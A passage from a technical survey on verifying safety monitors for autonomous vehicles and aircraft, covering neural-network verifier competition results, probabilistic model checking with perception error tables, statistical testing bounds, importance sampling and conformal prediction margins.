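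For a monitor, engineers can avoid much of this by dividing the work. Reachability analysis determines the unsafe region from the physics and the fallback, and the verifier then checks the monitor's output on that region in a single pass. This works only if the monitor takes the state itself as input.

### When the verifier is wrong

Most verification algorithms assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round. A standard 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, so a computer that adds 1 to 16,777,216 gets 16,777,216 again. At $x = 1$, the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + 16{,}777{,}216) - 16{,}777{,}216$ therefore outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, although its exact output is 1. A proof in exact arithmetic that the output is positive would not hold for the program in the vehicle. Trained networks seldom contain such extreme numbers, but much smaller rounding errors can change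 the sign of an output close to zero. The result can also depend on the order in which a processor adds the terms.

The competition's organisers ran into this when judging counterexamples. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that violated the problem's constraints by a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the output with one fixed version of a reference program. If the output meets the condition only to within 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that proved the property. The organisers say this makes borderline verdicts reproducible but can't make them independent of the software.

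Engineers can allow for rounding errors by adding a margin to the property. If they prove $m(x) \le -0.01$ instead of $m(x) \le 0$, rounding errors smaller than 0.01 cannot turn an alarm into a "safe" verdict. The PyRAT tool is stricter and includes rounding errors in its bounds when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 produced at least one incorrect result on the regular problems. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58 and α,β-CROWN one. Agate, a newcomer, had 955, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. These counts combine false proofs with invalid or missing counterexamples. False proofs are more serious than invalid counterexamples because they could lead engineers to put a defective monitor into service, rather than just waste a few hours of their time.

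False proofs are also harder to detect, because the organisers notice one only if they know the answer or another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT may be better at transformers, but it had ten incorrect results on other problems. A false proof on the transformer problems would probably go unnoticed, because their designers had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples.

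Two sets of problems in the competition test whether the verifiers give correct results. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers as networks, and it exposed 14 incorrect results from SuperSimple and one from CORA. The other, SoundnessBench, contains networks with planted counterexamples that are hard to find with ordinary attacks. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect results on this set, and α,β-CROWN gave one, its only error in the regular track.

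The tool in second place, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results that the competition could detect. It solved 3,108 regular problems, only 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

Even a tool that works correctly can report that a property holds without proving it. SobolBox bases this verdict on sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes such results as high-confidence but unsound. NNV has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone who relies on a verified monitor should therefore know which method produced the verdict, and preferably repeat the proof with an independent tool. A more thorough remedy, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is for each verifier to output its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check.

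### No formula for an image

All of these methods need a precise description of the unsafe inputs. When the inputs are speed and distance, the description is an inequality, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixels in a camera image show an obstacle 40 m ahead.

The usual substitute is to verify the network on small changes to a recorded image, but these rarely correspond to a hazard on the road. One set of 100 competition problems comes closer by modelling the movement of an indoor robot's camera, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of them. However, the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, so covering one metre of driving would take a very large number of such proofs.

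A more promising approach puts an image generator in front of the network. In one set of problems, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that describe the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks whether the estimate stays close to the input distance. A camera-based monitor for the braking car would need almost exactly this check. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12.

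In those counterexamples, the estimate may be wrong, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance, and only a person who looks at the image can tell which. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. The taxiing controller in the table has a generator of this kind, and nine tools solved all 60 of its problems. But if a generator has never learned to draw skid marks, no proof that uses it can rule out a failure like the one Torfah and colleagues found near the 1,000-foot markers.

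## Model checking a monitor that sees through imperfect sensors

Nobody can write a formula for the images that show a hazard, so analysts often leave the images out. They measure how often the perception network is wrong, put those error rates into a small model of the vehicle, and use a model checker to calculate how likely a violation is. The result covers the whole closed loop of camera, monitor, controllers and vehicle, but it can still be badly wrong if the model combines the error rates incorrectly.

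### Following every path of a finite model

A model checker works on a finite list of states and the possible transitions between them. It starts from the initial states, follows every transition, and records each new state until it finds no more. If it reaches a violation, the path there is a counterexample; otherwise the model contains no violation. Given enough time and memory, the search always ends, so it doesn't return "unknown" verdicts as reachability tools do. But someone first has to divide the continuous motion into a finite number of cells.

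A monitor can run such a search during operation. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) does this for a simulated rover that inspects a nuclear store and must abort its mission if it measures high radiation. After a high reading, every remaining path in the model ends in an abort, so the monitor reports that the mission can no longer succeed, and it does so before the rover has turned back. If the rover does something the model doesn't allow, the monitor rejects the run and makes no prediction.

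The same kind of search can handle a perception network by allowing it to output anything. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, applied this to the taxiing aircraft guided by TaxiNet. Their smallest model divides the taxiway into three strips and the heading into left, straight and right. Leaving the taxiway or turning more than 35 degrees is a violation. The checker found no violations when it assumed perfect perception. They then dropped that assumption, worked backwards from the violations to the readings that cause them, and turned the result into a monitor with seven states. The monitor raises the alarm when acting on the network's latest reading could lead to a violation.

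This monitor does not receive the aircraft's true position. It doesn't need it in the model, where the starting position and the commands so far determine where the aircraft is. On a real taxiway, they would not be enough, because a gust of wind or a slipping tyre would also affect the aircraft's position.

### From possible to probable

A network that may output anything can nearly always cause a violation, so engineers usually want to know how likely one is. For that they use a Markov chain, a finite model in which every transition has a probability that depends only on the present state. Let $p(s)$ be the probability of ever reaching a violation from state $s$. It is 1 in a violation and 0 in states that cannot lead to one. Elsewhere it satisfies

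$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s, s')\, p(s'),$$

where $P(s,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. A probabilistic model checker such as PRISM or Storm solves these equations for all states together.

Suppose a monitor checks for a hazard three times before it is too late to brake, and detects the hazard with probability 0.9 at each check. The chance of a crash is 0.1 when only the third check remains, 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 when two remain, and 0.001 when all three remain.

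Some things have no known probability, such as what another driver will do. A Markov decision process leaves these open as choices, and the checker computes the probability of a violation under the worst choices:

$$p(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s, a, s')\, p(s').$$

### A table in place of the camera and network

The 0.9 in this example has to come from somewhere. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023), much the same team took such figures from 11,108 taxiway images with known positions and headings. They ran TaxiNet on each image and counted how often it reported each heading:

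| True heading | Reported straight | Reported left | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67%) | 2,139 (30%) | 148 (2%) |
| Left | 91 (4%) | 2,010 (96%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (38%) | 211 (11%) | 1,017 (52%) |

This table and a similar one for the distance from the centreline replace both the camera and the network. At each step, the model draws a reading from the row for the true state, the controller picks a command for that reading, and the aircraft moves accordingly. If $\alpha(s)(y)$ is the probability of reading $y$ in state $s$, $g$ is the controller and $f$ the motion, the aircraft moves from $s$ to $s'$ with probability

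$$P(s,s') = \sum_{y\,:\,f(s,\,g(y)) = s'} \alpha(s)(y).$$

The table's size depends on the number of possible readings, not the size of the network, so the method works for networks far too large for the verifiers in the previous section.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time check that looks for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row it hands over to a fallback such as the pilot. Of the images, 82.1% passed, and the heading was right in 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. Working through the published PRISM code with the horizon set to four steps gives these approximate probabilities:

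| Violation | Without check | With check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Turns too far | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The check roughly halves both risks, although it raises the heading accuracy by only six percentage points. The aircraft usually goes out of bounds only after several wrong readings in a row, so a modest drop in the error rate cuts the risk by a larger proportion. For the same reason, the system tolerates a network that misjudges the heading in three images out of ten.

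Short horizons suit this aircraft because the system steers only between one waypoint and the next. Over longer runs, the risk builds up. When Păsăreanu and colleagues put their seven-state monitor into a similar probabilistic model, PRISM confirmed that the monitor prevented both kinds of violation, but the probability of at least one alarm approached 1 as runs got longer.

### Errors that come together

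In the taxiing model, each retaken image has an 82.1% chance of passing the check, regardless of whether the last one passed, so the chance of three failures in a row is only 0.6%. But retaken images tend to fail together, like the five camera checks in the first section, so the pilot may have to take over more often than the model predicts.

The example with three looks makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. Suppose visibility is poor in 1% of encounters, and the chance of detection is then only 0.2 at all three looks. In the other 99% it is still 0.9. The chance of missing the hazard three times is

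$$0.99 \times 0.1^3 + 0.01 \times 0.8^3 = 0.00099 + 0.00512 \approx 0.0061,$$

about six times the earlier figure. The rare encounters with poor visibility account for 84% of the misses.

The difference would barely change the average error rate. Over all encounters, the monitor detects the hazard at 89.3% of looks instead of 90%. An analyst who puts 89.3% into the model and treats the looks as independent gets a miss probability of 0.0012, a fifth of the true value. Testing on more images doesn't help, because the 89.3% is already correct. The error comes from assuming independence, when each miss makes it more likely that visibility is poor and that the next look will also miss. After two misses, the probability of poor visibility has risen from 1% to 39%, and the probability that the third look misses has risen from 11% to 37%.

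The analyst can repair the model by adding visibility to the state, which gives each look two versions with separate error rates. This requires knowing which condition causes the errors and having images taken with and without it.

Other work on driving supports the concern. According to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020), a system that overestimates a distance at one moment is likely to overestimate it at the next. In simulations for *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a car with faulty perception followed another vehicle. Raising the detection rate prevented more collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect than the rate. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception in automated driving, therefore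 lets the formula that turns single-frame errors into hazardous sequences vary with conditions such as rain.

### The same aircraft in the dark

*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) splits the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones and makes a separate error table for each. The network judged the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. In the dark, it often made the same error. When the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network reported this correctly in 499 dark images, but in 621 it reported that the aircraft was centred and turned to the left. A controller that acts on such readings will keep steering in the same direction.

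They then computed the highest probability of an error over two stretches of 20 time steps. An error means that the aircraft strays or turns too far. The aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 90%.

| Lighting in the two stretches | Highest probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
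| Average table throughout | 30.7% |

The last row uses one table for all images, as if the lighting changed at random at every step. The estimated risk is ten times the risk in good light and little more than half the risk in the dark. An airline that saw only this figure wouldn't know that it could remove most of the risk by restricting the system to daylight. Watson and colleagues advise taking the absolute probabilities "with a grain of salt" because the grid is coarse, but the difference between light and dark is too large to dismiss.

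Splitting the table works only for conditions someone has anticipated. Neither lighting table would apply to a snow-covered taxiway, but a model checker given either one would still return a precise probability.

### Intervals and worst-case choices

An analyst who doesn't know a transition's exact probability can use an interval Markov decision process, which gives each transition a range of probabilities. The checker then searches those ranges for the values that make a violation most likely.

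Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, give two reasons why a plain error table may be too optimistic. The measured rates come from a limited number of images, and perception varies within each cell of the grid. If a cell covers distances from 40 to 60 m, a detector might achieve 98% at the near end and 80% at the far end, so the cell's average would be wrong for both. Their method derives intervals that account for the limited data with a confidence interval, and for the variation within cells with a fitted curve of detection against the vehicle's state. They prove that the resulting model is conservative with high probability. In tests with an automatic braking system, including one with the object detector YOLO11 in a driving simulator, the model's safety estimates were conservative, unlike those of simpler models.

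How much protection an interval gives depends on what it covers. Here are four ways to treat the three looks, whose true miss probability is 0.0061:

| What the analyst leaves open | Highest miss probability |
|---|---|
| Average miss rate per look, between 10% and 11.5% | 0.0015 |
| Share of encounters with poor visibility, up to 3% | 0.016 |
| Miss rate at each look, up to 37.5% | 0.053 |
| Visibility, chosen freely | 0.512 |

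The first interval accounts for the error from measuring the average on too few images, but the model still treats the looks as independent, so the result is four times too low. The second describes the real cause and gives a usable bound. The third suits an analyst who doesn't know the cause. It must include the high miss rate that follows two earlier misses, and the checker applies that rate to every look, so the bound is almost nine times the true value. The fourth is safe in any weather, but it amounts to assuming fog in every encounter.

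The bounds also get looser over time. Watson and colleagues derived a bound for the taxiing aircraft that holds for any order of bright and dark stretches, provided the aircraft starts from a suitable range of positions. After $k$ stretches, the probability of an error is at most $1 - (1 - 0.306)^k$, which is 31% after one stretch and 84% after five. For a simulated race car on straight track, the corresponding bound is zero for any number of stretches, because the car stays within the set of states from which it can't fail.

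These bounds hold only if the real error rates fall within the intervals. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely that is in a new environment. They build an interval model from data in one environment and compute a lower bound on the probability of safe operation. They then use data from the new environment to estimate the probability that its error rates lie within the old intervals. A result might be "with 95% confidence, the system is safe in at least 99% of runs", and the confidence falls if the new environment looks different. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new error rates but give a weaker safety bound. In the example with three looks, allowing poor visibility in up to 10% of encounters instead of 3% would cover a foggier region but raise the bound from 0.016 to 0.052.

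### Monitors learned from interval hidden Markov models

The calculation so far goes from the true state to the readings, but a running monitor has only the readings and must infer from them how dangerous the state is. A hidden Markov model describes this situation as a Markov chain whose states the monitor cannot observe, where each state determines the probabilities of the readings. *Runtime Monitoring for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) assigns each state a risk, such as the probability of a crash within a given number of steps. The monitor estimates the current risk from the readings so far and raises an alarm if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

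Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, learn such a model from simulated runs and put an interval around each transition probability to represent the uncertainty left by the data. The monitor reports the highest risk given by any hidden Markov model that fits within the intervals.

Suppose the chance that an obstacle lies ahead is between 1% and 3%. The camera reports an obstacle in 90% of cases when there is one and in 5% when there is none. After one such report, the probability of an obstacle is

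$$\frac{0.9\,q}{0.9\,q + 0.05\,(1-q)},$$

where $q$ is the chance beforehand. This gives 15% for $q = 0.01$ and 36% for $q = 0.03$. With a threshold of 25%, the interval monitor raises the alarm, but a monitor that had settled on 1% would not. For longer sequences, Skurka and colleagues turn the choice of values within the intervals into a Markov decision process, and a model checker finds the worst case. The computing time grows only polynomially with the number of readings.

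At the start of learning, each interval covers almost everything from 0 to 1. Suppose the simulated runs visit a state $N$ times and a particular transition follows $k$ times. Each limit $I$ of that transition's interval then becomes

$$\frac{n\,I + k}{n + N},$$

where $n$ is the weight of the earlier evidence. With $n = 10$ and a starting interval from 0.01 to 0.99, a transition that follows 20 of 100 visits gets the interval 0.18 to 0.27. One that follows one of five visits gets 0.07 to 0.73. If new data contradict the old interval, the method uses a smaller $n$, so the old evidence counts for less. It also looks for sequences of readings where the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, and runs more simulations around those.

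Skurka and colleagues tested the interval monitors on a landing aircraft with vehicles crossing the runway, on two robots that must avoid each other, and on the board game snakes and ladders. They compared these monitors with an ideal monitor that is given the true probabilities but only the same sensor readings, so it also makes mistakes. The interval monitors missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, except in a version of the board game where the learner lacked some of the variables that describe the state. On the smaller landing model, their false alarm rate stayed close to the ideal monitor's.

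Hidden Markov models without intervals did worse. In one of the robot problems, they underestimated the risk for almost half of the sequences, though usually only slightly. Skurka and colleagues also built a model with dangerous regions that the system rarely visits, and there the errors were much larger. The plain models had learned from only a handful of samples in those regions and rated some high-risk sequences as low-risk. The interval monitors had wide intervals there and overestimated the risk. Two methods that learn directly from the readings, without a model of the system, were less accurate. One was designed for systems without random motion, which may explain part of the difference.

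The interval monitor never reports less risk than the ideal one if the true probabilities lie within the intervals. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities with unlimited data, provided the model has the right states, but this doesn't guarantee that the intervals contain the true values after any particular number of runs.

### Too many states

Most of the remedies in this section add states or computation. As with the grids in reachability analysis, every new variable multiplies the number of states, a problem known as state explosion.

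In the worst-case taxiing model, Păsăreanu and colleagues increased the number of strips across the taxiway from 3 to 101. The number of states rose from 99 to 92,709, because each state includes both the true and the estimated strip. Generating the monitor took 82 seconds instead of less than a tenth of a second. A finer grid also needs more data. With 101 strips and three headings, the 11,108 images would average 37 per true state, so the measured error rates would be much less certain.

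Intervals also take more computing time. For the probabilistic taxiing model, PRISM computed a single probability over 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds, but a tool that Păsăreanu and colleagues used to put confidence intervals around the result couldn't get beyond four steps in two hours. In one of the robot problems, with 2,161 states, the interval monitor of Skurka and colleagues took 20 milliseconds per risk estimate, which is fast enough for a car, while the plain model took 1.8 milliseconds. But on a landing model with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's, and on one with 21,520 states the experiment didn't finish within 12 hours.

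Watson and colleagues reduced the work by dividing long runs into stretches. For each kind of stretch, they computed a matrix giving the probability of ending in each state, then multiplied the matrices to get the result for any sequence. Computing the matrices for bright and dark taxiing took 80 seconds and only had to be done once. PRISM took 482 seconds to analyse a single sequence of 64 bright stretches from every starting state.

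## Drawing statistical guarantees from sampled tests

When a model has too many states for a model checker, a tester can still simulate it thousands of times under randomly drawn conditions and count the monitor's failures. From that count, the tester can calculate a statistical upper limit on how often the monitor fails.

### When no test fails

Suppose the monitor fails in a share $p$ of all approaches to an obstacle. The chance that $n$ independent, randomly drawn approaches all go well is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is 5% or less, a series of tests without a failure is good evidence that the true failure rate is below $p$. The tester therefore needs

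$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05.$$

For $p = 1/1000$ this gives $n \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999 = 2{,}994.2$, so 2,995 tests without a failure support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. For small $p$ the required number of tests is roughly $3/p$, so a bound ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests.

Aviation rules commonly require that catastrophic failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours ($10^{-9}$ per hour). To support that rate by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years to log that many hours.

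If $k$ of the $n$ tests fail, the condition becomes

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{n-i} \le 0.05.$$

One failure in 2,995 tests raises the upper limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 failures per 1,000 tests. Lowering it back to 1.0 takes about 4,740 tests in total, with no further failures.

It is tempting to fix the monitor after a failure and run the tests again until they all pass. But a monitor that fails once in 1,000 approaches has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests by luck. If ten successive versions are no better than that, the chance that at least one of them passes is 40%. (Sequential tests, which allow for repeated looks at the data, avoid this problem.)

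A clean result is also weak evidence about the monitor if few of the tests required an alarm. If only 1% of random approaches call for an alarm, 2,995 approaches contain about 30 that do. Thirty correct alarms support only the claim that the monitor misses fewer than about 10% of dangerous approaches. Similarly, 2,995 camera images from one drive do not count as 2,995 tests, because the same errors tend to repeat across images.

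### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing dangerous conditions more often than they occur, then correcting for this in the count. Let $p(x)$ be the real probability density of the disturbances $x$ and $q(x)$ the density the tester draws from. Each failure counts not as 1 but as $p(x)/q(x)$, and the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\; \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

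This sampling steers towards failures, as do the searches in the section on falsification, but it also yields a failure rate because the weights account for how strongly it steered.

The braking car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. If its monitor raises the alarm when the camera measures the obstacle at 58 m, the alarm comes too late whenever the camera overestimates the distance by more than 8 m. If the camera's error stays constant during an approach and is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 m, this happens in about 3 of 100,000 approaches. Ordinary sampling needs about 3 million runs to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10%. If the tester instead draws the errors from a normal distribution centred on 8 m, half the runs fail, and about 450 runs give the same precision.

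The method gives a misleading estimate when the tester has overlooked a way to fail. Suppose the car's software also discards readings that put the obstacle more than 6 m too near, treating them as glitches, and the monitor then misses the alarm too. Such readings occur in more than 1 in 1,000 approaches, so they raise the true failure rate more than 40-fold. But an error of −6 m is seven standard deviations from the centre of the tester's distribution, so 450 runs will almost never include one. The estimate stays at 3 in 100,000, and its calculated standard error remains small.

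Steering too hard causes a different error. If the tester centres the distribution on 16 m, nearly every run fails, but nearly all of these failures are so unlikely in reality that their weights are close to zero. The failures most likely in reality, with errors just above 8 m, are rare in the sample. The estimate from 450 runs is usually more than ten times too low. One or two runs contribute most of the total, which the tester can at least take as a warning sign.

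Splitting suits failures that build up over time. The tester defines intermediate levels on the way to a crash, saves the simulator's state whenever a run reaches the next level, and starts several new runs from that state. Suppose there are four levels, the last being the crash, and a tenth of the runs toward each level reach it. The failure rate is then $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 runs per level, the tester can estimate this rate to within about 20% from 4,000 partial runs. Ordinary sampling would need about 280,000 complete runs for the same accuracy.

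Splitting helps only if runs pass through the levels before they fail. Levels based on how far the camera's error has grown don't help with a camera that works perfectly until it freezes. Splitting also becomes unreliable if very few runs pass an early level. If only three of 1,000 do, every later run begins with one of those three histories, however many runs the tester starts.

Both methods depend on the assumed distribution of disturbances, especially on its extremes, where data are scarcest. If the camera's errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 m rather than 2 m, errors above 8 m are about 22 times as common. More simulation cannot reveal this mistake, because the simulator uses the same wrong distribution.

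### A safety margin from held-out cases

Failure counts can show that a monitor is not good enough, but they don't show how to correct it. Conformal prediction uses a similar sampling argument to calculate a correction. Suppose a learned monitor predicts the smallest gap that the car will keep from the obstacle if the fallback takes over now. A slow but accurate simulation can calculate the true smallest gap. For an error level of 1%, the tester proceeds as follows:

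1. Draw 999 states at random that played no part in training.
2. For each state, subtract the true gap from the predicted gap. The result, called the score, is positive where the monitor was too optimistic.
3. Sort the scores and take the 990th smallest, which is also the tenth largest. Call it $q$.
4. In operation, subtract $q$ from every prediction, and report "safe" only if the result is positive.

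If $q$ turns out to be 1.8 m, the monitor raises the alarm whenever it predicts a gap of 1.8 m or less.

The reason for the 990th score is a matter of counting. A new state has a score too, though nobody knows it yet. Together with the 999 old scores it makes 1,000. If the new state comes from the same source as the old ones, so that every order of the 1,000 is equally likely, then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It exceeds $q$ only if it is among the ten largest, so

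$$P(s_{\text{new}} \le q) = \frac{990}{1000} = 99\%.$$

Ties can only raise this figure. The monitor misses an alarm only if it overestimates the state's safety by more than $q$, so the probability that a new state is dangerous and the monitor reports it as safe is at most 1%. For $n$ calibration states and an error level $\varepsilon$, Cairoli and colleagues' general rule is to take the $\lfloor \varepsilon(n+1) \rfloor$-th largest score. At an error level of 1%, no such score exists with fewer than 99 calibration states, and the only valid choice is to raise the alarm every time.

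### What the 1% leaves out

The 1% limit is an average over all states, so if 1% of the sampled states are dangerous, a monitor could miss every one of them and still meet the limit. Cairoli and colleagues describe a variant that calibrates each class separately. For the car, the tester would calculate the margin from 999 dangerous states alone, which limits missed alarms to 1% of dangerous states. If dangerous states make up 1% of the sample, collecting 999 of them takes about 100,000 simulations. This limit is still an average over dangerous states, so the misses could all occur in fog.

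Another variant adapts the margin to each state. It divides every score by an estimate of how hard that state is to predict, so the margin is larger in fog than in clear weather. This spreads the errors more evenly across states if the difficulty estimates are good, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

The probability is also an average over possible calibration sets. The actual error rate varies between sets of 999 states, following a Beta distribution with a mean of 1%, and for nine sets in ten it lies between about 0.5% and 1.6%. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% for their own set should take the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th.

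A monitor gives many verdicts during a single approach to an obstacle, and any of them could be wrong. If it checks 50 times, the guarantee for single states allows up to a 50% chance of at least one error. To limit errors per approach, the tester has to calibrate on whole approaches, giving each one a single score, such as the largest overestimate at any check.

Finally, the counting argument fails if new cases differ from the old ones. If the only change is how often each kind of input occurs, the tester can reweight the calibration scores by the ratio of new to old frequencies, as in importance sampling. Suppose 1% of the calibration images show rain, but 10% of the images in use do. Each of the ten or so rainy calibration images then counts ten times as much and carries about 1% of the total weight, so the margin may depend entirely on the worst one or two of them. Reweighting does not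 help if rain also degrades the camera in a way the calibration images don't show.

### Rejecting doubtful predictions

A margin suits monitors that predict a number, but some monitors only classify states as safe or dangerous. For these, *Neural predictive monitoring and a comparison of frequentist and Bayesian approaches* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2021) uses conformal prediction to flag the verdicts most likely to be wrong. It builds on the networks of Phan and colleagues from the first section, which are trained to imitate a slow checker. The paper's checker, dReal, needed about one second per state for a cruise controller and more than two for a set of water tanks. The finished monitor takes about two milliseconds for either system, including the test of whether its verdict is reliable.

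That test works with the network's probabilities. Suppose the network gives a state a 97% probability of being safe. A label's score is one minus its probability, so "safe" scores 0.03 and "dangerous" scores 0.97. The monitor compares both with the scores that the correct labels received on 999 calibration states. If 400 of those scores are above 0.03, a score of 0.03 is ordinary, and "safe" has a p-value of about 0.4. If only two are above 0.97, the p-value of "dangerous" is below 0.003. At an error level of 1%, the monitor keeps every label whose p-value is above 0.01, so only "safe" remains. If both labels remain, or neither does, the prediction is unreliable.

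Confidence and credibility summarise this without a fixed error level. Confidence is one minus the smaller p-value, here more than 99.7%, and is low when the other label is also plausible. Credibility is the larger p-value, here 40%, and is low when the state resembles none of the calibration data. Bortolussi and colleagues train a second classifier to recognise wrong predictions from these two numbers. When it rejects a prediction, the system can switch to the fallback or run the slow checker.

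They tested the method on six systems, with 10,000 test states for each. The results are averages over five training runs.

| System | Variables | Correct predictions | Errors caught | Predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neuron | 2 | 99.79% | 100% | 3.95% |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 99.55% | 100% | 5.37% |
| Water tanks | 3 | 99.81% | 100% | 4.40% |
| Cruise controller | 4 | 99.88% | 100% | 3.63% |
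| Artificial pancreas | 6 | 99.64% | 100% | 4.97% |
| Helicopter | 29 | 99.43% | 97.21% | 6.12% |

The monitors rejected about 15 predictions for every actual error. A Bayesian alternative, which estimates uncertainty from a distribution over the network's weights, did worse. Its more thorough version caught 92% to 99% of the errors but rejected 7% to 22% of all predictions.

The conformal guarantee does not cover the 100% in the table, because the rejection rule is a trained classifier. For the pendulum, the rule caught all of the roughly 45 errors. By the zero-failure bound, this supports only a miss rate below about 6%.

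These monitors receive the exact state. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, repeated the experiment with incomplete and noisy measurements. One version of their monitor classifies the measurements directly, and another first reconstructs the state. For a pendulum with only a noisy measurement of its energy available, the direct version got 96.3% of its predictions right and rejected 27% of them. The version with reconstruction got 98.4% right and rejected 10%. Over all six systems, the average rejection rates were about 11% for the direct version and 9% with reconstruction. Retraining on rejected states lowered these rates to 8% and 6%. Measured coverage also rose, but retraining gives up the theoretical guarantee because the calibration set then contains more difficult states than the system meets in use.

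The guarantee also does not apply when the states come in close succession from the same run, as they do in any real vehicle. In tests with such data, the rejection rate rose to as much as 32%, but the conformal predictions still contained the right label in 93% to 96% of cases, close to the intended 95%. When the researchers made the sensors noisier than in training, the monitor for the water tanks made more errors and caught a smaller share of them, but it also rejected more predictions. They suggest treating a sudden rise in the rejection rate as a sign that something has changed.

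### Shrinking a learned safe set

The same statistics can correct a learned Hamilton-Jacobi value function, whose exact version is positive in safe states and negative in dangerous ones. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) starts from DeepReach, which trains a neural network to satisfy the equation that defines the value function. The paper's main example, three cars that must not collide, has nine variables, too many to solve on a grid. Because the network has errors, some states with a positive learned value are dangerous.

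Their remedy is to demand a value above some level $\delta$ instead of above zero, which shrinks the claimed safe set. They draw $N$ random states from the smaller set, simulate the learned controller from each, and count the $k$ runs that end in a collision. Then, with confidence $1-\beta$, the unsafe share of the set is at most the $\varepsilon$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

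This is the same formula as for tests with failures, and setting $k=0$ gives the zero-failure bound $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$. Lin and Bansal derive the formula from scenario optimisation, which chooses the best solution that satisfies a set of randomly sampled constraints and bounds the chance that this solution violates a newly sampled constraint. They also prove that the usual form of conformal prediction is a special case of this approach.

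Suppose a tester draws 10,000 states from the original safe set and 40 of them lead to a crash. At 95% confidence, up to 0.52% of the set may be unsafe. If the tester raises the level, which shrinks the set, and 10,000 new states drawn from the smaller set produce no crash, the limit falls to 0.03%. But the monitor then raises the alarm in every state removed from the set, including the safe ones.

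Because the formula allows for failures, the tester can accept a weaker safety guarantee in exchange for a larger set. An earlier method could certify only sets in which no sampled state failed. For the three cars, it produced a set with a volume of 0.56 that was at least 99.999% safe. Lowering the guarantee to 99.974% raised the volume to 0.81. The larger set is much more useful, but its permitted share of unsafe states is 26 times as high.

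Lin and Bansal set $\beta$ to $10^{-16}$, which makes the chance of an unrepresentative sample negligible. If no test fails, this takes only about 12 times as many tests as 95% confidence. Such a small $\beta$ also makes it safe to try several levels and keep the best, because even after a million attempts, the chance that any of the bounds is wrong would be at most one in ten billion.

The unsafe share is an average over the set, weighted by the tester's sampling distribution. A safety filter may spend much of its time near the set's boundary, because it intervenes there when the main controller keeps steering toward unsafe states. If the network's errors are concentrated near the boundary, as seems likely because the value there is close to $\delta$, the filter will encounter unsafe states more often than $\varepsilon$ suggests.

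### When the correction creates new cases

A corrected monitor switches to the fallback at different moments, so the system visits different states from those in the calibration data. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, encountered this problem in a simulated overtaking manoeuvre with ten variables. The car has to pass a slower vehicle without leaving the road or hitting either that vehicle or an oncoming one. They trained five value functions that differed only in their random starting weights, each with its own fallback. For each one, they calculated a conformal margin from 10,000 states, taking only one from each run to keep them independent. The score was how much the network overestimated the safety that its fallback then achieved.

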